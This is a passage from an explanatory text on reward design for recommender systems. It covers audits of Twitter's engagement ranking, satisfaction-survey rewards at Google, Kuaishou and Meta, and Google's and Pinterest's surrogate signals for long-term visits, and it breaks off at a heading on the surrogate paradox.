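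The Facebook documents don't show whether users wanted the angry posts, since people choose whom to follow and some may enjoy a fight. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter (now X) designed to separate what users choose from what they react to. Twitter's ranking at the time used predictions of about ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", also had a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so the ranking wasn't purely a count of activity.

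In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, without seeing the ranked feed first. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the leaning and the hostility to the other side. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological ones.

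| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so the engagement formula worked by that measure. But it was barely better than no ranking at showing users the tweets they said they wanted, and for political tweets it was worse. Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

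Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's selection. But the re-ranking reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side, and hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the selection became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

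The re-ranking was exploratory and used only twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement formula had already selected. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it doesn't show whether feeds change political attitudes over months. The main comparison is more reliable, since Milli and colleagues registered their outcomes and analysis in advance and got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, rated the tweets.

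In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal responsible. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched their own fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15).

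Likes and reposts correlated with users' values, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the actions, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, if every other action had the weight of a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the points. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since the behavioural sample had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

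X has since replaced much of its ranking software but kept the weighted sum. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, which documents the code X released in January 2026, describes a model related to Grok that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement. The final score is a weighted sum of those predictions.

### Working out what each user's signals mean

Better weights would fix only some of these errors, because the same action can mean different things from different people. An angry emoji may express agreement with an angry post or dislike of it. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites studies in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. A fixed weight on clicks therefore overstates older users' satisfaction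 and counts some dislike as approval.

Their method assumes that each recommendation leaves the user in one of three hidden states: satisfied (a reward of 1), indifferent (0) or dissatisfied (−1). It tries to infer the state from the feedback instead of assigning weights to actions. To do this, it trains a model to predict which item the system showed, given the user and her response. If a user's response depends only on who she is and how she feels about the item, it can help identify the item only if she feels differently about different items.

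Let p be the probability that the system shows an item, and q the probability that the model gives to that item once it knows the response. If the response means indifference, Bayes' rule gives

q = p × P(indifferent to this item) / P(indifferent overall).

The probability in the numerator is at most 1. Maghakian and colleagues assume that users are indifferent to more than half of what they see, so the denominator is more than ½ and q must be less than 2p. If q is above 2p, the user wasn't indifferent.

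For example, a system shows one of ten items at random, so p = 0.1. The user always comments on one of them and ignores the other nine. A comment identifies the item with certainty, so q = 1, far above the threshold of 0.2. Silence leaves nine equally likely items, so q = 0.11 and the method infers indifference. (Real systems don't show items at random, so the method reweights its data to imitate one that does.)

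The factor-of-two test detects a strong reaction but not whether it is good or bad, since this user might comment on the item because she loves it or hates it. An earlier version with only two states, satisfied or not, sometimes optimized for clearly negative feedback on a real platform, because dislikes are also rare and informative. The three-state version therefore needs one signal the designer knows is negative, such as a dislike. A strong reaction that comes with this signal gets a reward of −1/α, where α is the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users give the signal. Every other strong reaction gets a reward of 1.

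In one simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. With α = 0.2, five dissatisfied responses would on average bring one reward of −5 and four mistaken rewards of +1. The total would be −1, so the system would still learn to avoid the item. If each dislike had counted as −1, the total would have been +3.

Maghakian and colleagues also tested the method on simulated readers of five American news outlets, using Facebook posts from 2016. They compared it with two simple rewards modelled on Facebook's, one for emoji reactions and one for comments. The comment reward worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and the New York Times. The emoji reward maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers. The inferred reward did well for all five groups. The test estimated "true" satisfaction from the posts' feedback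 counts, and the method was given the information that "angry" was negative, while the simple rewards were not. Neither simple reward was Facebook's full formula.

The production test, which is more informative, ran on an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The three-state method got 1.07 times the clicks, 1.03 times the likes and 1.07 times the dislikes of the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. All three confidence intervals include 1, so the test showed no clear difference, although the paper's discussion calls the result an improvement. The result still has some value, because the method performed about as well without anyone setting weights for clicks and likes. The two-state version raised dislikes by 34%. In a separate comparison, the three-state method got about 30% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than a system rewarded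 only for clicks.

The method replaces the choice of weights with assumptions about users. It requires that each kind of response from a given user always reflects the same state, which an accidental click violates. It also requires that the user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. Facebook's documents contain a counterexample: a "haha" on a joke is a compliment, but users in Myanmar took one on a serious post as an insult. Watching time would be even worse because it depends on the video's length. Four minutes of viewing rules out every shorter video, which helps the model guess the item even if the user was bored, so the test could mistake a long video for a strong reaction. The method also learns one recommendation at a time, as a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 would, so it would not learn which items bring users back even if it measured satisfaction perfectly.

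## Asking users and predicting the missing answers: Google's satisfaction reward

A platform can ask users how satisfied they were instead of guessing from their clicks and comments. Few users answer, so the designer has to predict most of the answers before a recommender can learn from them. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes a reward that uses such predictions, which they built at Google and tested for over a month on a large commercial platform. They first presented the design at a 2021 workshop, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*.

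Google researchers compared users' one-to-five ratings of more than two million interactions with the completion ratio, the share of an item's length that the user spent on it. Higher ratings went with higher median completion, but completion varied widely within each rating, and interactions with similar completion ratios had quite different ratings. A reward based on completion alone would therefore give the same value to a video the user regretted and one she loved if she watched the same share of both. Likes and dismissals are less ambiguous, but most users never use them.

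The platform sends the survey to all users at the same rate, and each survey covers one item sampled from the user's recent history. Only about 2% respond, and asking about every item would be disruptive, so the platform gets roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. If the designer added answers to the reward only where they existed, nearly every recommendation would still receive a reward based only on engagement.

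### How a REINFORCE recommender learns

The satisfaction reward trains a recommender that uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating values as Q-learning does. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted it for YouTube, where the policy chooses among millions of videos. The policy gives every item a probability. After each recommendation, the algorithm changes the network's parameters in proportion to

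Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here Rₜ is the cumulative reward from this recommendation onwards, and the second factor is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the item shown. An item followed by a reward of 10 gets an update ten times as strong as an item followed by a reward of 1. An item followed by no reward gets no update, and its probability falls as the others rise, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

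This works as described only if the policy being trained also chose the items. In practice the data come from older recommenders' logs, and training raises an item's probability many times simply because those recommenders showed it often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem by Chen and colleagues. There are ten items, item i earns a reward of i, and the old policy shows it with probability (11 − i)/55, so the worst item appears ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the learned probabilities are proportional to reward times past exposure, or i × (11 − i). Items 5 and 6 get about 14% each, while item 10, the best, gets less than 5%.

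Off-policy correction remedies this by multiplying each push by π(a | s)/β(a | s), the item's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. An item counts double if the old policy showed it half as often as the new one would. With this correction, the learner in the simulation finds item 10. YouTube's logs mix the choices of several recommenders, so Chen and colleagues estimate β with a second output of the same network. They also add a correction for showing several items at once, because the standard correction tends to put all the probability on a single item.

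An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later recommendations in the session. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, so a few unusual sessions would dominate training. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current item and accept a small bias. Matveev and colleagues keep several ratios, which gave higher offline estimates of cumulative reward on music data than keeping one.

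### A second head that predicts satisfaction

Christakopoulou and colleagues add another output, or head, to this network. The policy head and the new satisfaction head share the lower layers, which summarise the user's history and represent each item. The policy head chooses items, and the satisfaction head predicts the probability that the user would rate an item 4 or 5. The huge amount of engagement data used to train the shared layers also helps the satisfaction head.

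An error in a network's output normally changes every layer that contributed to it. The designers stop this process, known as passing back the gradient, at the satisfaction head's own layers, so a wrong survey prediction can't directly distort the summaries that the policy depends on. But the head can then use only the information that the policy's training has put into those summaries. If some quality of a video matters for satisfaction but hardly affects engagement, the summaries may omit it.

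Training starts with the engagement reward alone. Once the satisfaction head predicts well enough, the reward becomes

R̃ₜ = engagement reward × imputed satisfaction.

Imputation means filling in missing data with a model's predictions. The simplest version multiplies engagement by the predicted probability. The version that worked best does this only if the probability is above 0.75, and otherwise sets the reward to zero. In the invented example below, engagement is minutes watched, and each row is a single recommendation with no later rewards.

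| Video | Minutes | Predicted satisfaction | Plain product | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| C | 8 | 0.76 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| D | 8 | 0.74 | 5.9 | 0 |

Plain multiplication still ranks A first, because its three extra minutes outweigh its lower prediction, while the cut-off ranks B first. In the live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly raise satisfied engagement. One likely reason is that most predictions are fairly high, and a factor that runs from 0.7 to 0.9 for most items can't offset viewing times that differ several-fold. Raising the prediction to a power above 1 spreads the factors out (squaring it gives A a reward of 4.9 and B 5.7), which helped plain multiplication slightly.

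Rows C and D show that the cut-off can turn a small prediction error into a large difference in reward. Their predictions differ by 0.02, less than such a model's likely error, yet C gets a reward of 6.1 and D gets zero. As written, the formula also multiplies the whole cumulative reward by the prediction for the current item, so an item below the cut-off gets no credit for a long, satisfying session that follows it.

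The cut-off may also work poorly for users who rate harshly. In offline tests, the user's history and context alone predicted ratings as well as all the information about the item did, which suggests that ratings depend heavily on who is rating. Using both worked better than either alone. If a user rates everything harshly, most of her predicted ratings may fall below 0.75, in which case the policy learns little from her sessions about what she likes. A cut-off relative to each user's own average might avoid this.

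The paper calls the method reward shaping, but the new reward is meant to change which policy is best, so the theorem about potential-based bonuses doesn't apply to it.

### The live test

The A/B test compared the new reward with an engagement-only reward in the same REINFORCE recommender. The recommender only nominates candidates, and a separate model ranks them and determines what users see, so large effects were unlikely.

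| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |

The first two rows show the main results, both statistically significant, but they measure satisfaction only indirectly. Survey answers are too rare to cover most interactions, so the platform uses another model to predict how users would have rated each item, and combines the predictions with measured engagement. The paper calls these predicted scores "ground truth", although they are estimates.

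The model behind the metric is separate from the satisfaction head and differs in design and inputs, so the recommender can't raise the metric just by exploiting quirks of its own head. However, both models predict survey answers, and if the people who answer are unrepresentative, both will probably err in the same direction. Christakopoulou and colleagues also found that predicting whether a rating would be 4 or 5 worked better than predicting the rating itself. They suggest this may be because the metric's model was trained on a similar objective. If so, part of the measured gain comes from making the two models agree.

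Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, since the satisfaction head used none of them as inputs or targets. All three improved, and the fall in dismissals is the largest change in the table. I would infer at most a modest improvement in how people received individual items, and the safer conclusion is that users rejected fewer recommendations. The paper reports no effect on return visits, although in separate work on the same kind of recommender, researchers at Google have included early behaviours that predict later visits in the reward.

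### Who answers the survey

Satisfied users answer more often. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, from the same Google group, showed this for a large recommender in an earlier paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found something similar in a customer chat service, where people who left no rating probably had worse experiences.

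Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers of a video get the survey, and 3% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. The platform receives 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones. A model trained on these answers would estimate that 75% of viewers were satisfied, which is right at Google's cut-off, when the true figure is 50%.

The 2020 study corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides the weight of each answer by the predicted probability of getting it. In the example, the good ratings count for 30/0.03 = 1,000 and the bad ones for 10/0.01 = 1,000, which recovers the true 50%. In a live test, this correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, and did so most among the user groups with the lowest response rates. The group with the highest response rate did slightly worse.

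The weights work only if the model can predict who is likely to answer from the user, the item and the context. If it can't distinguish the two groups in the example, it predicts a 2% response rate for everyone, all the answers get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 75%. Satisfaction itself affects who answers, but the platform doesn't know how satisfied the users who don't answer are.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same correction to TikTok's surveys. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For the satisfaction survey, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases where users were least likely to answer. This is encouraging, but AUC could be calculated only for the reluctant users who did answer. Yu and colleagues also concede that some people may answer at random, and reweighting by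 response rate can't fix that.

A related problem for the satisfaction reward is class imbalance. Most ratings are high, so a model can be right most of the time by predicting that everything is satisfying. To counter this, Christakopoulou and colleagues gave ratings of 1 to 3 extra weight in training, and weights of 3 or 5 gave the best predictions. They then adjusted the predictions to match the actual proportion of satisfied answers. This adjustment restores realistic probabilities for people who answer surveys, but it also restores any bias caused by people who don't. In the example above, it would bring the prediction back to 75%.

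Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't remove the bias either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that when answering is optional, a treatment can change who answers as well as how users feel. The 1.89% fall in one- and two-star answers could mean that fewer people were dissatisfied, or that dissatisfied people answered less often. Dislikes and dismissals also fell, which makes the first explanation more likely.

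### Borrowing feedback from similar users

A designer can fill in missing feedback by looking up what similar users did, instead of training a network to predict it. *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a user's reward for an item by averaging the rewards of her nearest neighbours, the users whose histories or profiles most resemble hers. It then lowers the estimate if those neighbours are not very similar to her, which discourages the policy from relying on poor matches.

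They tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. Unusually, its test set records how 1,411 users responded to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so a simulation can look up real responses to almost any recommendation. ROLeR's policy earned a cumulative reward of 33.2 per session, compared with 20.5 for DORL, the method it builds on, and 36.7 for a policy trained on the true rewards. ROLeR's improved representations of users and items explain some of the gain, since adding them to DORL raises its reward to 24.4, but better reward estimates seem to account for most of it.

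But the reward on KuaiRec is viewing time, so ROLeR fills gaps in an engagement signal without making it more consistent with satisfaction. The method would also work poorly with surveys. In KuaiRec's training data, users have watched about 16% of the videos, so about eight out of 50 neighbours have watched any given one. If one view in 2,000 came with a survey answer, the neighbours would supply an answer for only about one video in 250.

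### Training on the answers without imputing a reward

Kuaishou's survey data are sparser still. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of users click on it, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Users report whether they are satisfied with the video, and they can answer "uncertain".

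Their system, EASQ, has no imputed reward and no cut-off. It gives the questionnaire its own small set of parameters and its own prediction network, so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times don't drown it out. It then uses pairs of videos, one rated satisfying (x⁺) and one not (x⁻), to adjust the main ranking model π. The method, direct preference optimisation, comes from the training of language models, and it minimises

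−log σ( 0.1 × [ log π(x⁺)/q(x⁺) − log π(x⁻)/q(x⁻) ] ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In language models, q is usually a frozen earlier copy that keeps the new model from drifting too far. In EASQ, q is the questionnaire network, which keeps learning from new answers. The loss falls as the main model separates the two videos more clearly, and the push is stronger if the questionnaire network already separates them well.

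Li and colleagues compared EASQ offline with their own version of Google's satisfaction head. They used NDCG, a score that is higher when preferred videos are ranked nearer the top. EASQ scored 0.373 to the head's 0.348 in one part of the app, and 0.378 to 0.355 in another. The comparison favours EASQ somewhat, because it tests how well each model ranks videos that users rated, whereas Google designed its head to supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

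In a seven-day A/B test, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53% in the two parts of the app, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Time in the app rose by about 0.4% and 0.3%, so the gain in satisfaction did not reduce use. A seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04% in both. But the questionnaire appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half the video, so users never rate videos they skip right away, and EASQ does not correct for who chooses to answer.

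### Asking whether users intend to come back

A satisfaction rating may also be the wrong thing to ask for if the goal is continued use. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a different question on a large social media platform run by Meta. The survey could appear immediately after any video, including a skipped one. It asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like that video, and it asked others whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests. Each version drew about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

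Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. Past and same-day behaviour alone gave 78.0% accuracy. Adding users' answers to the question about returning raised this to 83.0%, but their answers about time well spent and interests made no significant difference. For users with little recorded activity, the question about returning raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.70.

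This is awkward for satisfaction rewards, since "worth your time" is close to what Google's survey measures. Still, showing videos that score high on the new question may not make people return. A habitual user may say she is likely to come back because she always does, whatever she has just watched. The model accounts for 28 days of past activity, which removes some of this effect, but it doesn't account for her plans for the next day.

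The live test is therefore more informative. A simple model predicts the probability p that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely", and the ranking changes only when the prediction is fairly confident:

- if p is above 0.76, the item's ranking score gets a fixed bonus;
- if p is below 0.38, its score falls in proportion to 0.38 − p;
- otherwise its score stays the same.

Google's cut-off would give an item with a prediction of 0.60 no reward, while Meta's rule would leave its score unchanged. Meta's rule seems the safer way to use such uncertain predictions.

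Over 14 days, reports of content fell by 1.36%, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%, and sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. The effect on sessions is the one that bears on retention, and it is barely larger than its margin of error. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value for users. The new question is closer to retention than a satisfaction rating is, but it still measures what people expect to do, and the answers are so sparse that the platform has to predict nearly all of them.

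## Finding early behaviours that predict later visits: Google and Pinterest

Few users answer surveys, but all of them leave a record of what they watched, saved and came back to. If some early behaviour predicts how often people will visit months later, a designer can reward that behaviour. This reward is dense because the behaviour shows up within minutes or days. It is consistent only if causing more of the behaviour also causes more visits, which doesn't follow from the prediction alone.

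Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for early behaviours that predict later visits on a Google platform with billions of users. They followed two million people who rarely visited. Within five months, 2.3% of them, about 46,000, had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the median time to switch was 14 weeks. Some people switched within a month, while others' visit frequency rose and fell for much longer. A recommender rewarded only for this change would wait about three months for a signal that is nearly always zero.

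### What came before frequent visits

The Google team grouped items into 10,000 topic clusters and measured each user's behaviour in two-week periods. The candidate behaviours were:

- how diverse the user's topics were;
- how often she consumed an item again;
- what share of items she consumed for a long time or nearly to the end ("high-quality" consumption);
- what share of her topics she kept returning to;
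- how long she took to come back to the home page, the search page and the page that plays items.

The main measure of diversity was entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i in what the user consumed. Entropy grows with the number of topics and with how evenly she divides her attention among them. A second measure subtracts the logarithm of the number of topics, which leaves only the evenness. People who became frequent visitors rose on the first measure and fell on the second. They took up more topics but concentrated on a few favourites.

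To choose among the behaviours, the team trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a frequent visitor. It used only the first four weeks of behaviour and reached a test AUC of 0.691, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Part of its predictive power came from how much people consumed. When the team trained the model separately on six groups of users who consumed similar amounts, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63.

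In every band, the time between home-page visits was the most useful predictor, and entropy or its recent change was among the top five. The team chose these two as surrogates. They argue that a behaviour that stays important across resampled groups of users is more likely to be a cause. Resampling protects against flukes, but it can't rule out a common cause such as free time, which would be present in every sample.

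### Two multipliers

The team put each surrogate into the reward of a REINFORCE recommender of the kind that Google used for its satisfaction reward. With r₀ as the original reward, the diversity version is

r = r₀ × exp[ m × (H with the item − H without it) ], with m = 5.

Both entropies cover the same two weeks of the user's history. Suppose that she has watched 15 cooking videos and 5 football videos, which gives an entropy of 0.562. (For simplicity, each video here has one topic, whereas Google assigned each item to three.)

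| Next video | New entropy | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.549 | −0.013 | 0.93 |
| Football | 0.598 | +0.036 | 1.20 |
| Travel | 0.727 | +0.165 | 2.28 |

If the original reward is 10 for the cooking video and 5 for the travel video, the new reward is 9.3 for cooking and 11.4 for travel, which reverses their ranking. This result depends heavily on the diversity measure. On the evenness measure, the same travel video lowers diversity by 0.24, and its multiplier would be 0.30 instead of 2.28.

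The multiplier is also very sensitive for users with short histories. If a user has consumed only one item in two weeks and the next one is on a different topic, her entropy rises from 0 to log 2, and the multiplier is 2⁵ = 32. Google most wanted to influence infrequent visitors, but a single item is weak evidence of how broad their interests are.

The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover this formula, although both use a difference between the values of two states. The theorem applies when the designer adds the difference to the reward, but this formula uses it to multiply the reward. Suppose that entropy rises by 0.1 with one item and falls by 0.1 with the next, and that each item has a reward of 1 before the adjustment. Added bonuses of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel. The multipliers, 1.65 and 0.61, would cancel if training multiplied rewards together, but it adds them, so the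 total reward is 2.26 instead of 2.

Even an added version would not cancel exactly, because old items drop out of the two-week window, which changes the entropy without any bonus or penalty. The change of objective is deliberate, so the evidence for the reward has to come from live tests.

The home-page version is

r = r₀ × [ 1 + c × 1(quick return) ], with c = 10.

The indicator 1(quick return) equals 1 if the user consumes the item and then returns to the home page for another high-quality consumption within a set time. The team tried 5, 10 and 20 for c, and 10 worked best. With c = 10, an item worth 3 earns 33 if the user returns in time and 3 otherwise.

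This multiplier has a weakness that the entropy version avoids. A habitual user comes back quickly whatever she has watched, so nearly all her items get eleven times their original reward. The system therefore learns little about which items brought her back, and her sessions count for more in training than those of someone who rarely returns.

In live tests, the entropy reward significantly raised Google's main measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting. Both gains grew during the test, as did the number of topics people consumed. The home-page reward raised visiting frequency, mostly among infrequent visitors, and raised the number of satisfied consumptions.

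These randomised results are much better evidence than the forest's predictions. The diversity result is the more convincing one because its reward doesn't include visits. The other test rewarded home-page visits, which are part of visiting frequency, so it partly shows that the recommender got more of what it was rewarded for. Google also tested only behaviours that did well in the screening and none that did badly, so the experiments support these two surrogates more than they support the method of finding them.

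### Pinterest and the problem of volume

Pinterest is a service for browsing and saving images, called Pins. A user can open a Pin in a closer view, called a closeup, and continue from there to related Pins. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest screened about a thousand candidate signals by three criteria. A signal had to correlate with future visits, not only with activity at the time; be observable during the session or soon after; and remain predictive when the model also took related signals into account.

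The team took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and predicted whether they would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them were. This horizon is much shorter than Google's five months. A random forest predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70.

Users do more of nearly everything on busy days, so the team compared two ways of measuring each signal. One ranked the day's activity against the user's own past. The other divided the number of actions by the number of Pins the user had seen, then subtracted the user's usual rate. For several signals, the two measures correlated with later visits in opposite directions.

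| Signal | Against the user's past | Per Pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow engagement with many categories | + | − |
| Clicks on Pins | + | − |
| Variety of Pins that start an exploration | + | − |
| Use of many parts of the app | + | − |
| Saves | + | + |
| Exploration from Pin to Pin | + | + |
| Deep engagement with many categories | + | + |

Suppose a user normally sees 50 Pins and clicks on 5, a rate of 10%. One day she sees 200 and clicks on 12, so her clicks more than double but her click rate falls to 6%. If days like this don't lead to more visits, a reward for clicks would mostly encourage scrolling.

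The reversal doesn't prove that clicking drives people away. How many Pins someone sees depends partly on how good the recommendations are, so dividing by that number may remove some of the effect the team wanted to measure. The usual rate is also uncertain for people who were active on two days at most. It is safer to conclude that clicks don't reliably predict later visits, while saves and exploration from Pin to Pin predict them under both measures.

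The team also found that sessions in which people saved and opened Pins lasted longer, and that people came back sooner after longer sessions. The median difference in return time between sessions above and below 20 minutes was about 2.7 hours. They infer a chain in which deeper actions lead to longer sessions, then to quicker return visits and higher retention, but acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Even if each step in such a chain correlates with the next, the first step may not correlate with the last, as the surrogate paradox below shows.

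### Three kinds of downstream reward

Pinterest's first reward pays for deeper engagement later in the session:

R = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ × w(action at step i).

Here w is the value of a save, download or screenshot, and is zero for any other action. If all three are worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a save two steps after the recommendation and a download four steps after it give 0.9 + 0.729, or about 1.63.

The second is a penalty for Pins that people open and quickly abandon:

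R = −λ × (number of closeups shorter than δ seconds with no valuable action afterwards).

The third rewards engagement with new interests. It equals 1 if the user engages with a Pin whose similarity to each of their existing interest clusters is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Pinterest used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and a threshold of 0.6 worked best.

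The table gives the results on the home feed. A "successful session" includes at least one action such as a save, search, closeup or download.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Time spent | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper engagement | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Abandoned closeups (revised version) | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

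The gain in weekly active users is the best evidence about retention. Successful sessions include those with the saves and downloads that the first reward counts, so that metric can rise without anyone visiting more often. In tests elsewhere in the app, the deeper-engagement reward raised successful sessions by 0.15% on related Pins and 0.14% in notifications, where it also raised weekly active users by about 0.11%.

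Pinterest does all of this without reinforcement learning. It trains a supervised ranker, a model that learns to predict recorded outcomes, and sorts Pins by a weighted sum of the predictions, much as Facebook did with posts. The deeper-engagement reward and the penalty add outcomes for the ranker to predict, and the penalty has a negative weight in the sum. The new-interest reward doubles the weight of certain examples during training. A separate program tunes the weights in the sum to improve retention metrics while keeping immediate engagement steady.

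The deeper-engagement reward still brings the ranker close to reinforcement learning. Its discounted sum resembles the value function Q, except that it covers only one session and assumes the existing recommender makes the later choices. Ranking items by a prediction of this sum is like taking a single step of policy improvement.

### A threshold that failed for less active users

The penalty for abandoned closeups went wrong at first. Closeups shorter than a second rarely led to saves or further exploration, and people often left the app right after them. They were also about as common as saves, which made them attractive as a dense negative signal. The team compared seven versions offline, with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. The shortest threshold produced too few examples and the longest produced too much noise, so the team launched a test with the same one-second threshold for every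 user.

Overall results on the home feed improved. But as the test went on, engagement and retention began to fall among what Pinterest calls non-core users, who are broadly the less active ones. The penalty also led more people to go from the home feed into related Pins, but they engaged less in other parts of the app.

For each group, the team then plotted the chance of a later valuable action against the length of the closeup. The chance rose sharply at around one second for core users and at around half a second for less active users. A closeup of 0.7 seconds was therefore a bad sign for a core user but not for a less active one. With a single threshold, the ranker was probably learning to hide Pins that less active users had looked at briefly and liked well enough.

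In the second launch, the threshold was one second for core users and half a second for everyone else. A month-long test produced the gains in the table. Reports and hidden Pins decreased, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive in both groups. The team had also retuned the weight of the penalty, so the thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. On related Pins, where people look at each Pin for longer, the best threshold was two seconds.

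An average across all users would have hidden this failure, and a shorter test might have too. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a routine check for such cases that scores an existing proxy and looks for the groups of users in which it fails.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor reward

Twenty-six experts from online platforms and universities broadly agreed at a workshop that behaviours and long-term outcomes correlate for reasons other than cause and effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, give the example of free time: people who have more of it use an app more both now and later. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that the common practice of regressing a late outcome on early ones can select misleading surrogates if something else causes both. The same objection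 applies to Google's and Pinterest's forests.

The standard requirement, which Ross Prentice set out for medical trials in 1989, is the surrogate condition. Let T show which recommender the user had, S her early behaviour, X what the platform knew about her beforehand, and Y her later visits. The condition, in the form that concerns averages, is

E[Y | S, X, T] = E[Y | S, X].

In words, once the platform knows S and X, knowing which recommender she had must not improve its prediction of her later visits. This condition can fail if the recommender affects later visits other than through the early behaviour. It can also fail when there is no such effect, as a small example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows.

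Let U be the user's free time, which the platform can't see, and let T be 1 under the new recommender and 0 under the old one. Early use is S = U + T, and later visits are Y = S + U. Under the old recommender, S = U, so Y = 2S, and a surrogate model trained on that data predicts two more visits for each extra unit of early use. The new recommender adds one unit of early use without adding any free time, so visits rise by only one, half the predicted gain.

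### The surrogate paradox

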